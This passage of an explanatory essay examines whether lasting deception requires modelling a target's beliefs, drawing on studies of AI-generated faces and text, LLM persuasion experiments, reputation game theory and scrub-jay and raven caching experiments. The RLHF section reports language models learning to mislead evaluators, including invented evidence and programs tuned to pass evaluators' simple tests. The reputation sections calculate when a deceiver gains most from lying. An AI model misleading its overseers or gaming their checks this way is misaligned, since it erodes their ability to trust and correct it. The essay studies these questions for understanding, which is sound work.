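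A 2026 follow-up included faces from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, people again found the AI faces more trustworthy than real ones. ThePrint reports that 169 participants told real faces from fake ones with an average accuracy of 58.4%. That is higher than in 2022, but the faces were different, so the increase doesn't show that people are learning to tell them apart.

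Another possibility is that synthetic faces gain trust because they are closer to an average face. Ivory and Nightingale (2026) set out to test this idea in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces*. If it is right, a generator could produce trustworthy-looking faces just by learning what faces have in common, without any information about who will look at them.

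The ratings differ by only about 8%, and people risk nothing by calling a stranger's photograph trustworthy, so these studies are weak evidence about whether anyone would send the stranger money. But people may also fail to look for better evidence if they think they can spot a fake. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 125 people, 36 of them exceptionally good at recognising faces, which found that people overestimate their ability to spot AI faces.

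A warning may help a little. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but gave lower ratings when told AI had made the picture.

### Signs of a human author

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) examines the cues people use to decide whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and home-rental listings. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

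The participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing at random. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made a text seem AI-written with the features that AI-written texts really had.

| Feature of the text | Effect on readers' judgements | What it really indicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to seem AI-written | 23% more likely to be AI-written |
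| Repetition | 8% more likely to seem AI-written | 47% more likely to be AI-written |
| Grammatical errors | 5% more likely to seem AI-written | 15% less likely to be AI-written |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Seemed AI-written | More often human-written |
| First-person speech or family topics | Seemed human-written | No significant link |

The researchers then trained programs to predict these judgements. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but that was enough to pick out AI-written texts that would seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human writing, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. The programs had no information about the new participants. A weak prediction of what people in general will think can therefore be very useful to a deceiver with many versions to choose from.

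The language models in these experiments are now old, and the result depends on the setting. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. Those who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI in about three out of four debates, but this didn't seem to protect them from being persuaded. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, although they may have guessed it was an AI because it argued well.

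### Whether it helps to know the person

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much more persuasive AI becomes when it has information about the person it is talking to. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement twice, and most of them talked in between with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. In the simplest personalised version, the model received the person's first rating and their written reasons for it. Other versions used models trained with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.

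Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. In the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the conversations shifted opinion by 8.5 points without personalisation. This bears directly on premise 5, because a belief-tracking deceiver would want to know, among other things, a person's reasons for holding a view, and having those reasons in advance made little difference.

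But the models without this information could still infer things about people from their messages during the conversation. A fixed 200-word message by the model GPT-4o, which could not change in response to the reader, shifted opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the roughly 9-point shift from a conversation with the model.

The style of argument mattered much more than personal information. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts were often wrong. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under the instruction to provide facts and evidence. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

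Giving many facts may persuade people partly because they take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention this as one of several explanations for why AI models persuaded people better than elite debaters did. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

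Listeners hardly noticed when the claims were false. The correlation between a speaker's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's impression that the speaker had lied or made things up was only 0.05. A large number of claims is therefore a cue that AI can produce very easily, whether or not the claims are true.

### The case for personal information

Salvi and colleagues' debates seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal information. The researchers assigned each of 900 participants a side on a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a ten-minute debate against either a person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who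 lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had personal information. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. Personal information may have helped a great deal, but the experiment can't rule out that it had no effect.

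The two designs also differed in how much personal information could help. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. The models in the British experiments had up to ten turns and could make dozens of claims. Suppose there are ten possible arguments, and each listener would be persuaded by exactly one of them. A speaker who picks one argument at random persuades 10% of listeners, and one whose information doubles the chance of picking the right argument persuades 20%. A speaker with time for all ten persuades everyone without knowing anything about the listeners, provided the other nine arguments do no harm.

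Participants in the debates also had to argue for an assigned side, which tended to harden their views, while those in the British experiments just discussed a statement. Salvi and colleagues had only 50 debates for each combination of opponent, information and type of topic, so their estimates are far less precise.

Later experiments mostly support the view that personal information adds little. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment closest to the transit case, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It was either warm or neutral, and it explained the arguments either in general terms or through the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

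The neutral assistant that used general terms was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive, and using both did no better than using neither. With every version, most people who had approved the budget later rejected it. Since everyone talked to an assistant, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The assistant also told people that its tailored answers were based on their background, which may have put some of them off.

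Tailoring can also fail because the deceiver has the wrong information about its target. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies, and messages tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. A deceiver that is unsure about its target may therefore do better with a generic message.

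Trust may also grow without personal information. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, so it may matter more when a deceiver needs its target to reveal something.

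### Training that rewards approval

A deceptive cue can also enter a system without anyone choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well. This training rewards correct answers only to the extent that people recognise them as correct.

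Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly improved correctness.

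The evaluators also became worse at catching errors. On the reading task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards. With a more general reward based on the preferences of a public chatbot website's users, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

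The wrong answers had become more consistent and came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wen and colleagues had learned from a pilot study that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, and they had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set. The resulting programs often passed the evaluators' tests, which the model had never seen, but failed on harder cases.

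These models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. British experiments on political persuasion give some later evidence on larger models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This loss of accuracy is much smaller, but it also came from rewarding replies for their effect on people instead of their truth.

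### A model of people in general

A program that predicts people's ratings is a model of people, but it need not model any particular person. Let *a*(*m*, *i*) be the chance that person *i* approves message *m*. A system trained on everyone's pooled approvals can learn the average of *a*(*m*, *i*) over all people, and so find the message that does best overall. To find the best message for each person, it also has to learn how people differ and which kind of person it is dealing with.

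The benefit of that extra knowledge depends on how much people differ. Suppose half the transit reviewers are engineers and half are planners. Polished maps persuade 60% of each group, technical tables persuade 70% of engineers and 30% of planners, and passenger stories persuade 30% of engineers and 70% of planners. A system with only the averages would use maps and get 60% approval. A system that can tell the groups apart would show tables to engineers and stories to planners, and get 70%. If maps persuaded 69% of each group, identifying the reviewer's profession would add only one percentage point.

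The small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments could therefore mean that people respond to political arguments in much the same way, or that they differ in ways the models failed to predict.

Even a very good general model is limited as a tool for lasting deception because it describes how people responded when developers collected the ratings. Once the transit reviewers learn to ask for the waiting time at each stop, a model trained on their earlier approvals will keep favouring the flattering average. New ratings would correct the model, much as rejection by hosts changes a cuckoo finch's eggs, and the system would not have to represent what any reviewer suspects.

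### Telling when a cue is losing its force

To tell whether a cue still works, a judge has to know how often bad designs have it. The overall frequency is a poor guide. In the earlier example, as the cue becomes worthless, the share of designs with careful documents rises from 20% to 80% among bad designs but only from 74% to 80% among all designs, a rise that an office could easily miss. The office should therefore count how many of the designs that failed, or that a random audit found to be flawed, had careful documents. If the share is close to that among sound designs, the reviewers should stop relying on the documents.

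They can then look for a cue that is hard to fake. Producing the cue should take less effort and risk than approval is worth if the design is good, and more if it is bad. A cue that is equally hard for everyone to produce also discourages honest designers. For example, the office could require a forecast of passenger numbers at each stop and then test it by running buses along the route for a month. Someone with a good design needs little extra work to pass, while someone with a bad one must either forecast poor results or risk missing the forecast.

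A more demanding check can reveal errors that an evaluator's own tests miss. In one case that Wen and colleagues studied, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

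## Finding when the target's belief must guide the deceiver: reputation in repeated games

A deceiver that keeps dealing with people who check its statements and remember the results has to tell them the truth some of the time and choose when to lie. For example, a bus operator that runs buses on a route for a month can see whether a passenger forecast was right, and so whether to trust the same forecaster next time.

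Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give an example from the Second World War. The Red Orchestra was a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. When the Germans gained control of it, they kept transmitting and at first sent accurate, important information. They presumably wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false report would do the most damage.

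Economists study such cases as repeated games, in which the same players meet several times and can respond to what happened before. One player is unsure of the other's type, such as whether an adviser is honest. The adviser's reputation is the probability the target assigns to the adviser being honest, given what the target has observed. If lasting deception ever requires tracking what a target believes, it should in these games, because the best moment to lie depends on that probability.

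### Where the models came from

The first models were about price wars. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in several towns and faces a possible rival in each town in turn. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. Reasoning backward from the last town implies that the chain should never fight, even though fighting the first few rivals seems a sensible way to scare off the rest. In the last town, no later rivals remain to scare off, so the chain will share the market, and the rival there knows it. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore won't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

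Kreps and Wilson solve the puzzle by giving the rivals a small doubt that the chain might be a type that enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain can then benefit by acting as if it were that type. Suppose a rival gains *b*, a number between 0 and 1, if the chain gives way, and loses 1 − *b* in a price war. With *n* towns left, the rival stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain enjoys price wars is above *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half and ten towns are left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to keep the rival out. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same idea in a companion article.

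Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applied this kind of uncertainty to trust. Someone becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

### Choosing when to lie

Suppose a target thinks an adviser is as likely to be honest as not. An honest adviser always tells the truth, and the target assumes that a dishonest one does so half the time. The target checks every report afterwards. If the reputation is *p* before a report that proves true, Bayes' rule makes it

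*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

afterwards. The reputation therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 after one, two and three true reports. One exposed lie takes it to 0, since an honest adviser never lies.

Now suppose the adviser is dishonest. The target relies on advice in proportion to its trust, so a lie earns the adviser 100 times its reputation. A true report earns nothing, and after each one the target has an 85% chance of asking for another report.

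| True reports so far | Reputation | Gain from lying now | Expected gain from one more true report, then a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 67 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 89 | 80 |

The adviser does best to tell the truth twice and then lie. More generally, waiting to lie is better than lying immediately when 0.85 × 2*p*/(1 + *p*) is greater than *p*, which is true when *p* is below 0.7. Each true report adds less to the reputation than the one before, while the risk of losing the target stays the same.

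This rule assumes that every report matters equally. If the next report will be worth five times as much as this one, an adviser with a reputation of 0.80 should wait, because the later lie has an expected gain of 378. If the current report is the valuable one, even an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 should lie now and take 250.

The target's belief is a state variable, meaning that it sums up everything in the past that matters for the next choice, so two histories that lead to the same reputation call for the same move. The chain-store model also has this property, but Kreps and Wilson say they were lucky to find so simple a solution. If a price war costs the chain more than it gains from keeping a town to itself, a rival's choice near the end also depends on what happened in the previous few towns. A deceiver may therefore need to know more than the target's current belief.

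### Why a tally can replace the belief

In this example, the adviser's best move depends on the target's belief, but the adviser doesn't have to represent that belief. Its reputation after *k* true reports is always 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ), so the number of reports determines it. "Lie once your reputation passes 0.7" and "lie after two true reports" therefore produce the same behaviour. An adviser that follows the second rule only keeps a record of its reports, which contains no information about the target except that it is still asking.

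The same is true whenever the deceiver can see everything that shapes the target's belief and the target's starting point is known. Let *h* be the history both sides have seen, *g*(*h*) the belief it produces, and *f* the rule that turns a belief into the best move. The best move is then *f*(*g*(*h*)), so a single rule can link histories directly to moves. A deceiver that has acquired this rule never needs to work out *g*(*h*). It could acquire the rule by trial and error on many similar targets, much as cuckoo finches acquired matching eggs.

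A rule learned this way may fail on a different target. If a sceptic's trust starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, it rises to 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80 over four true reports, and the best time to lie is after the fourth. An adviser that still lies after two true reports can expect to gain 36 instead of 42, about a seventh less.

The loss is larger when the target's decision is all or nothing. For example, the transit reviewers might approve a design without checking it only if the system's reputation is at least 0.75. If the system submits a misleading design when their belief is 0.5, it gains nothing and may be exposed. A deceiver that tracks beliefs could handle both kinds of target with one rule, if it could learn each target's starting belief.

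### An experiment with a tempting moment to lie

The target in the example wrongly assumes that dishonest advisers lie at random, while the real one saves its lie for the best moment. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models such targets, who have only coarse knowledge of how others behave and adopt the simplest explanation that fits it. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this way of reasoning with the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

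Their later experiment tested the idea on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. In the standard version, a sender and a receiver played 20 periods together. In each period, the sender learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver then guessed the number and found out whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver guessed badly, and receivers knew only that these people lied half the time on average.

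A receiver who took that average at face value would start with a reputation of 0.2 and reach 0.8 after four true messages, like the sceptic above. She would then put the probability of a lie in the fifth period at only 10%. In fact, about 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth period, so after four true messages a receiver was slightly more likely to be facing one of these senders than a computer. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

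If receivers had foreseen all this, the tactic would have been less profitable. Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that senders would then have had to spread their first lies over the first five periods, with only 14% waiting until the fifth. A sender who has told no lies yet should lie with a probability of 48% in the first period, 46% in the second, 39% in the third and 20% in the fourth, and always in the fifth. Although working out these probabilities requires reasoning about beliefs, a sender can follow the schedule just by counting periods and using a source of random numbers.

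The receivers did learn from experience. They played five rounds, each with a newly assigned sender. In the last two rounds, 30% of those who had already met the tactic became more cautious in the important period, compared with 3% of those who had not. In another version, where receivers also knew that human senders gained from receivers' mistakes, the tactic paid well for the first two rounds but then earned about the same as other tactics. The senders weren't always good at exploiting trust either, and only 5% of them used the tactic when the game ended after the fifth period.

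A fixed schedule of truths and lies can beat inexperienced targets, but it may not work for long when targets know what the deceiver wants. These results don't show whether the successful senders thought about the receivers' beliefs. Many probably did, but a program that told the truth four times and then lied would have earned just as much.

### When the deceiver cannot see what the target has learned

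A tally works as long as it matches what the target knows, but private checks can make the two differ. Suppose the transit reviewers start with a belief of 0.5, check each past forecast with a probability of one half, and tell nobody which ones they checked. After two true forecasts, their belief may be 0.50, 0.67 or 0.80, depending on whether they checked none, one or both. If they approve an unchecked design only when the reputation is at least 0.75, a deception at that point works only one time in four, whereas it would work every time if the checks were public.

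We can calculate how much knowing the reviewers' belief would help the deceiver, keeping the 85% chance that the office asks again each time. With public checks, a deceiver that waits for two true forecasts succeeds about 72% of the time. With private checks, a deceiver that can only count its true forecasts does best to wait for five, and succeeds about 36% of the time. Knowing when the reviewers had made their second check would raise that to about 55%. Waiting longer can therefore make up for some of the missing information, but the deceiver risks losing the target while it waits.

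The reviewers' behaviour may reveal what they have checked. For example, they might ask fewer questions once they trust the system. A deceiver that lies once the questions stop is still keeping a record, but that record must include the target's reactions as well as the deceiver's own reports.

Other gaps between the record and the belief are harder to fill:

- **Targets share information.** A system may have a perfect record with one city, but lose its reputation there overnight when another city reports a bad line.
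- **Targets forget.** After an exposed lie, a simple tally treats the relationship as finished, even if everyone who remembers the lie has left.
- **Targets start from different beliefs.** A newspaper article about another company's failed design could lower the prior before the first report.

The deceiver could learn a separate rule for each of these events if they happened often enough. But the list of rules would soon become very long, and it would not cover new combinations of events. A representation of what the target knows is useful because many different events can change it, and the deceiver can then use a single rule to choose the next move.

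Sometimes it also matters what targets think other targets know. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's point that a chain's reputation can survive even when every rival knows the chain would rather not fight, as long as each rival is unsure whether the others know it. The chain may then fight to impress the others, so each rival has a reason to stay out. Someone who tracked only what each rival had learned about the chain would wrongly conclude that the bluff was over.

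The deceiver may also be uncertain about the target. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the chain faces a single rival that can enter repeatedly, and it doesn't know whether that rival would back down in a price war. Two probabilities then summarize the past, one for the rival's belief about the chain and one for the chain's belief about the rival. Each side may keep fighting, hoping the other will give in, as in a game of chicken. If both sides had seen the whole history, a sufficiently detailed record of it could replace both probabilities.

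### Why reputations fade

In the examples so far, a checked lie always ends the adviser's reputation. Real checks are often inconclusive, since even an honest forecast can turn out wrong. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 90% of the time and a dishonest one's 80%. A wrong forecast then halves the odds that the adviser is honest, while a correct one raises them by an eighth. An adviser with a reputation of 0.80 drops to 0.67 after one wrong forecast and needs six correct ones to recover.

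But a dishonest adviser cannot keep this up indefinitely. It is wrong twice as often as an honest one, so its odds fall by about 4% per forecast on average, and a reputation of 0.80 falls to 0.20 after roughly 60 forecasts. That would take about 60 years in an office that receives one forecast a year, but only about two and a half days on a website that publishes one every hour.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved a much more general result in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004). When everyone sees the same imperfect evidence, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if the others knew its type. An adviser who gains by lying therefore cannot permanently keep a reputation for honesty. If the target became almost certain that the adviser was honest, a little extra lying would hardly affect that belief, so the adviser would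 be tempted to lie more, and the evidence would eventually reveal its dishonesty. Their *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extended the result to cases where the deceiver cannot observe the target's beliefs.

These results support the claim that deception of wary targets decays, but they also show that tracking beliefs would not prevent the decay, since the deceiver in these models already reasons as well as a player can and its reputation still fades. The theorems describe only what happens eventually, so a reputation may outlast the decisions that matter. They also assume that the player's type never changes. If targets think a company's management may have changed, old evidence counts for less. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* examines that possibility.

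A deceiver can also choose lies that leave little evidence. In a financial-market experiment, the economist Marie Claire Villeval and a colleague found that reputation did not eliminate fraud, because people replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. The transit system can easily deny that its flattering average is deceptive, because the average is accurate. To choose such a statement, a deceiver has to know what the target can verify, but this may be the same for every target and may never change.

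### Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its target

The tally shows that one particular deceiver doesn't need to represent belief. A different kind of argument is that any agent with broad enough abilities must have learned how its environment works. If that environment includes people, the agent might inevitably have a model of them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state of the environment to another, and they show how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. They give the agent an either-or goal, such as making an action succeed at most three times in ten tries or more than three times. A capable agent commits to the easier alternative. Raising the threshold from three to four,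 five and so on shows where the agent switches alternatives, and the switching point reveals its estimate of the action's chance of success.

Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* its maximum shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

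For an event that happens half the time, an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still small and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

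The theorem has several assumptions that matter for deception.

- The agent sees the complete state of the environment. A target's belief is normally hidden.
- The probabilities stay the same over time. A target that learns breaks this assumption unless its belief is part of the state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other. A target that never trusts a proven liar again makes this impossible.
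- The agent is competent at a range of goals with several steps. A deceiver with one good trick may not be.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. This exception could cover a deceiver that seeks only the next approval. The researchers add that their theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, and that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

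Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes some of these assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the environment. However, the goals in this version still refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes need not know the hidden part of the environment. This limit is important because a system rewarded for approvals can observe whether it has met its goal, but a system asked to make the reviewers believe something can't.

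*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) asks what an agent has to remember when it cannot see everything. Suppose two offices look the same today but, because of their different pasts, one has an 80% chance of approving a design and the other has a 20% chance. An agent that bets on the outcome will be right half the time on average if its memory doesn't distinguish the offices, and 80% of the time if it does. An agent that bets well must therefore remember something that separates them. Nayebi's result covers only distinctions that the agent's tasks test, and a belief about the hidden state is just one form the memory can take. Two agents can also make the same best bets on every test while basing them on different probabilities.

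Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion about actions. If two hidden conditions require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a memory that distinguishes them. Their proof does not assume that the agent updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, as some game-playing AI systems do. If a single action works well enough in both conditions, such as a message that persuades trusting and suspicious people equally well, the agent may not need to distinguish them.

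Together, these theorems support the premise that a system must learn to predict people's reactions to some extent if it is to deceive many different wary targets over a long period. But they do not show that it must represent beliefs. A system could meet this requirement by remembering which offices had asked for the waiting time at each stop and not giving those offices the flattering average. That record would not help with an office that had never asked for those figures but had just hired an engineer from a city that had been misled by the average.

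## Testing whether a deceiver represents what its target knows: birds and children

Hiring a new engineer creates a good test of whether the system tracks beliefs. Suppose two transit offices with identical histories with the system each hire an engineer, one from a city that the flattering average misled and the other from a city that never used the system. Suppose also that the system has never dealt with a new hire before. If it leaves out the average only at the first office, it has responded to the engineer's knowledge, which its record of that office doesn't contain. If it sends both offices the same design, it may only be keeping a record.

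Researchers have run versions of this test on animals and young children for decades. A jay can't explain why it moved its food, and a three-year-old's explanation may not be reliable.

### Changing only what the target knows

The general test is to change what the target knows, hold fixed everything the deceiver has learned to respond to, and see whether the deceiver's behaviour changes. The second step is difficult because the deceiver can only find out about the change through something it perceives, and it may have learned to respond to that. For example, a bird that moves its food when a rival faces it may understand that the rival can see, or it may have learned that food tends to disappear after a rival's head has pointed that way. Sceptics call this the "logical problem" of such experiments. It also makes a drongo's new call after a failed theft poor evidence of belief tracking, since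 the drongo may have learned to respond to the failure itself.

One solution is to use a cue that is new to the deceiver and matters only because of what it implies about the target. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a test of this kind proposed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Chimpanzees would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that they could tell apart only by colour. They would then meet other chimpanzees wearing the goggles for the first time, so they could not have learned from earlier wearers to treat the two kinds differently. If they did treat them differently, they would probably be using their own experience of the goggles to work out what the wearer could see.

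The first few encounters matter most. After that, a chimpanzee could simply learn that it is safe to steal from anyone in red goggles.

A positive result is more convincing if several kinds of behaviour change together. Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal represents a mental state when it groups many causes and effects under one internal code. Suppose a rival can find out about hidden food in five ways, and a bird can protect the food in four. A bird with separate habits would need up to 5 × 4 = 20 links between signs that the rival knows and its own responses. A bird that represents whether the rival knows needs only 5 + 4 = 9. If it learns a sixth sign, it needs one new link, and all four responses should follow immediately, whereas a bird with separate habits would have to learn four new links one at a time.

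A negative result is harder to interpret. A chimpanzee that ignores the goggles may have forgotten which pair was opaque, so the experimenter has to test its memory separately.

### Jays that hide their food again

Western scrub jays bury food and steal from one another. Hiding food is concealment more than deception, but a jay that hides food also benefits from knowing what a possible thief knows. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes experiments that Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published in 2001. Jays buried worms in ice cube trays, either alone or with another jay in the next cage, and got the trays back in private a few hours later. In one series of trials, jays re-hid 44% of the worms they recovered if they had buried them in view of another bird, compared with 6% if they had buried them alone. When a jay had filled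 one tray in company and another in private, and got both back together, it re-hid more worms from the tray that the other jay had seen. Only jays that had stolen food themselves behaved this way.

No other bird could see the jays when they recovered their food, so the jays weren't reacting to a watcher in front of them. But they might have been remembering a bird that had faced the tray and reacting to that, which would require only a record of that event.

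*Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When* (Dally, Emery and Clayton, 2006) describes a later experiment showing that jays remember which individual watched them bury particular food. According to Milius (2006), they used elaborate ruses to hide it again if the original watcher was nearby. This behaviour can be explained if the jays remember which bird watched each tray, though not if they remember only that some bird watched. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals* reports the researchers' own view that this ability doesn't require a humanlike theory of mind.

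Van der Vaart's team found that the earlier results might need even less than a list. They programmed a "virtual bird" with an imperfect memory, a preference for burying food far from other birds, and a tendency to hide more food under stress. It then behaved as follows:

1. A watcher causes stress, so the bird moves some of its food around while the watcher is there.
2. It later remembers burying worms in more places than actually contain any.
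3. When it is alone, it searches some of the empty places, and each failure adds to its stress.
4. The stress makes it hide food again.

Like the real jays, the virtual birds reburied more food if they had first buried it in front of another bird than if they had buried it alone, and more if the watcher was dominant than if it was subordinate. They also reburied food more often from the tray nearer the watcher. They had put fewer worms in that tray, so they more often failed to find one there. When they recovered their food, they did not remember whether anyone had watched them bury it.

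This match is less impressive because the researchers adjusted three parameters to make the virtual birds behave like the jays. But they used the same values for both simulated experiments, and the results depended only mildly on those values. A simulation like this can show that an experiment's results don't require theory of mind, but not that the jays lack it. Van der Vaart and colleagues accept this, and that they need an extra assumption to explain how jays keep track of individual watchers, perhaps that seeing an earlier watcher revives the stress a jay felt when it buried that food.

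The simulation also predicts that any stress should make jays hide food again, even if no other bird is involved, such as when an experimenter secretly removes some of a jay's worms. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* describes a test of whether real thefts increase caching, and rejects the stress explanation. This is evidence against one simple account of the jays' behavior, but they could still be relying on a memory of which birds were near which tray.

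### Ravens and the peephole

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed the watcher. They used two rooms joined by windows, with a peephole in each window's cover. Ravens first hid food while other ravens were next door. The peepholes were closed, and the windows were either open or covered. When the windows were covered, the ravens could hear the others but not see them.

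Each raven then learned to use a peephole to watch a person hide cheese in the next room, where it could afterwards go and find the cheese. In the test, the researchers covered the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven sounds in the empty room next door. If the ravens understood that a rival could look through the hole as they had, they should hide their food as if a rival might be watching.

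They did so by hiding food faster, and returning less often to improve the hiding place, than when the windows and peepholes were closed. The statistic for speed is the most extreme that nine birds can produce, so all nine must have been faster. If the peephole had made no difference, the chance of all nine changing in the same direction would be 1 in 256.

The ravens' speed did not differ significantly between the peephole and the open window after a correction for making three comparisons. Without the correction, the difference was significant (p ≈ 0.03), so the ravens may have treated the peephole as less of a risk than the open window.

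The ravens had no gaze to react to and had never seen another bird at the peephole, so the experiment rules out the main alternative explanation for the jays' behaviour. It also counts against the stress account, which predicts that watched birds will return to their food more often.

Another explanation is still possible because the researchers never tested the open hole without the raven sounds. During training, an open hole had meant cheese next door, so a raven might have hurried because it expected more cheese. The ravens went back to look at their food about as often as before, which is some evidence against this, but a silent trial with an open hole would be a better check.

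The ravens also failed a harder version of the test. An open hole gave a view of only part of the room, so a bird that understood this should have hidden its food out of view. On average, the ravens hid 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not statistically significant. At best, then, they represented that a rival might be able to see, without working out what it would see. This goes beyond remembering past watchers, but it is not evidence that ravens attribute false beliefs. Bugnyar and colleagues say that most researchers in this debate see little evidence that any nonhuman animal does.

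### Children's first lies

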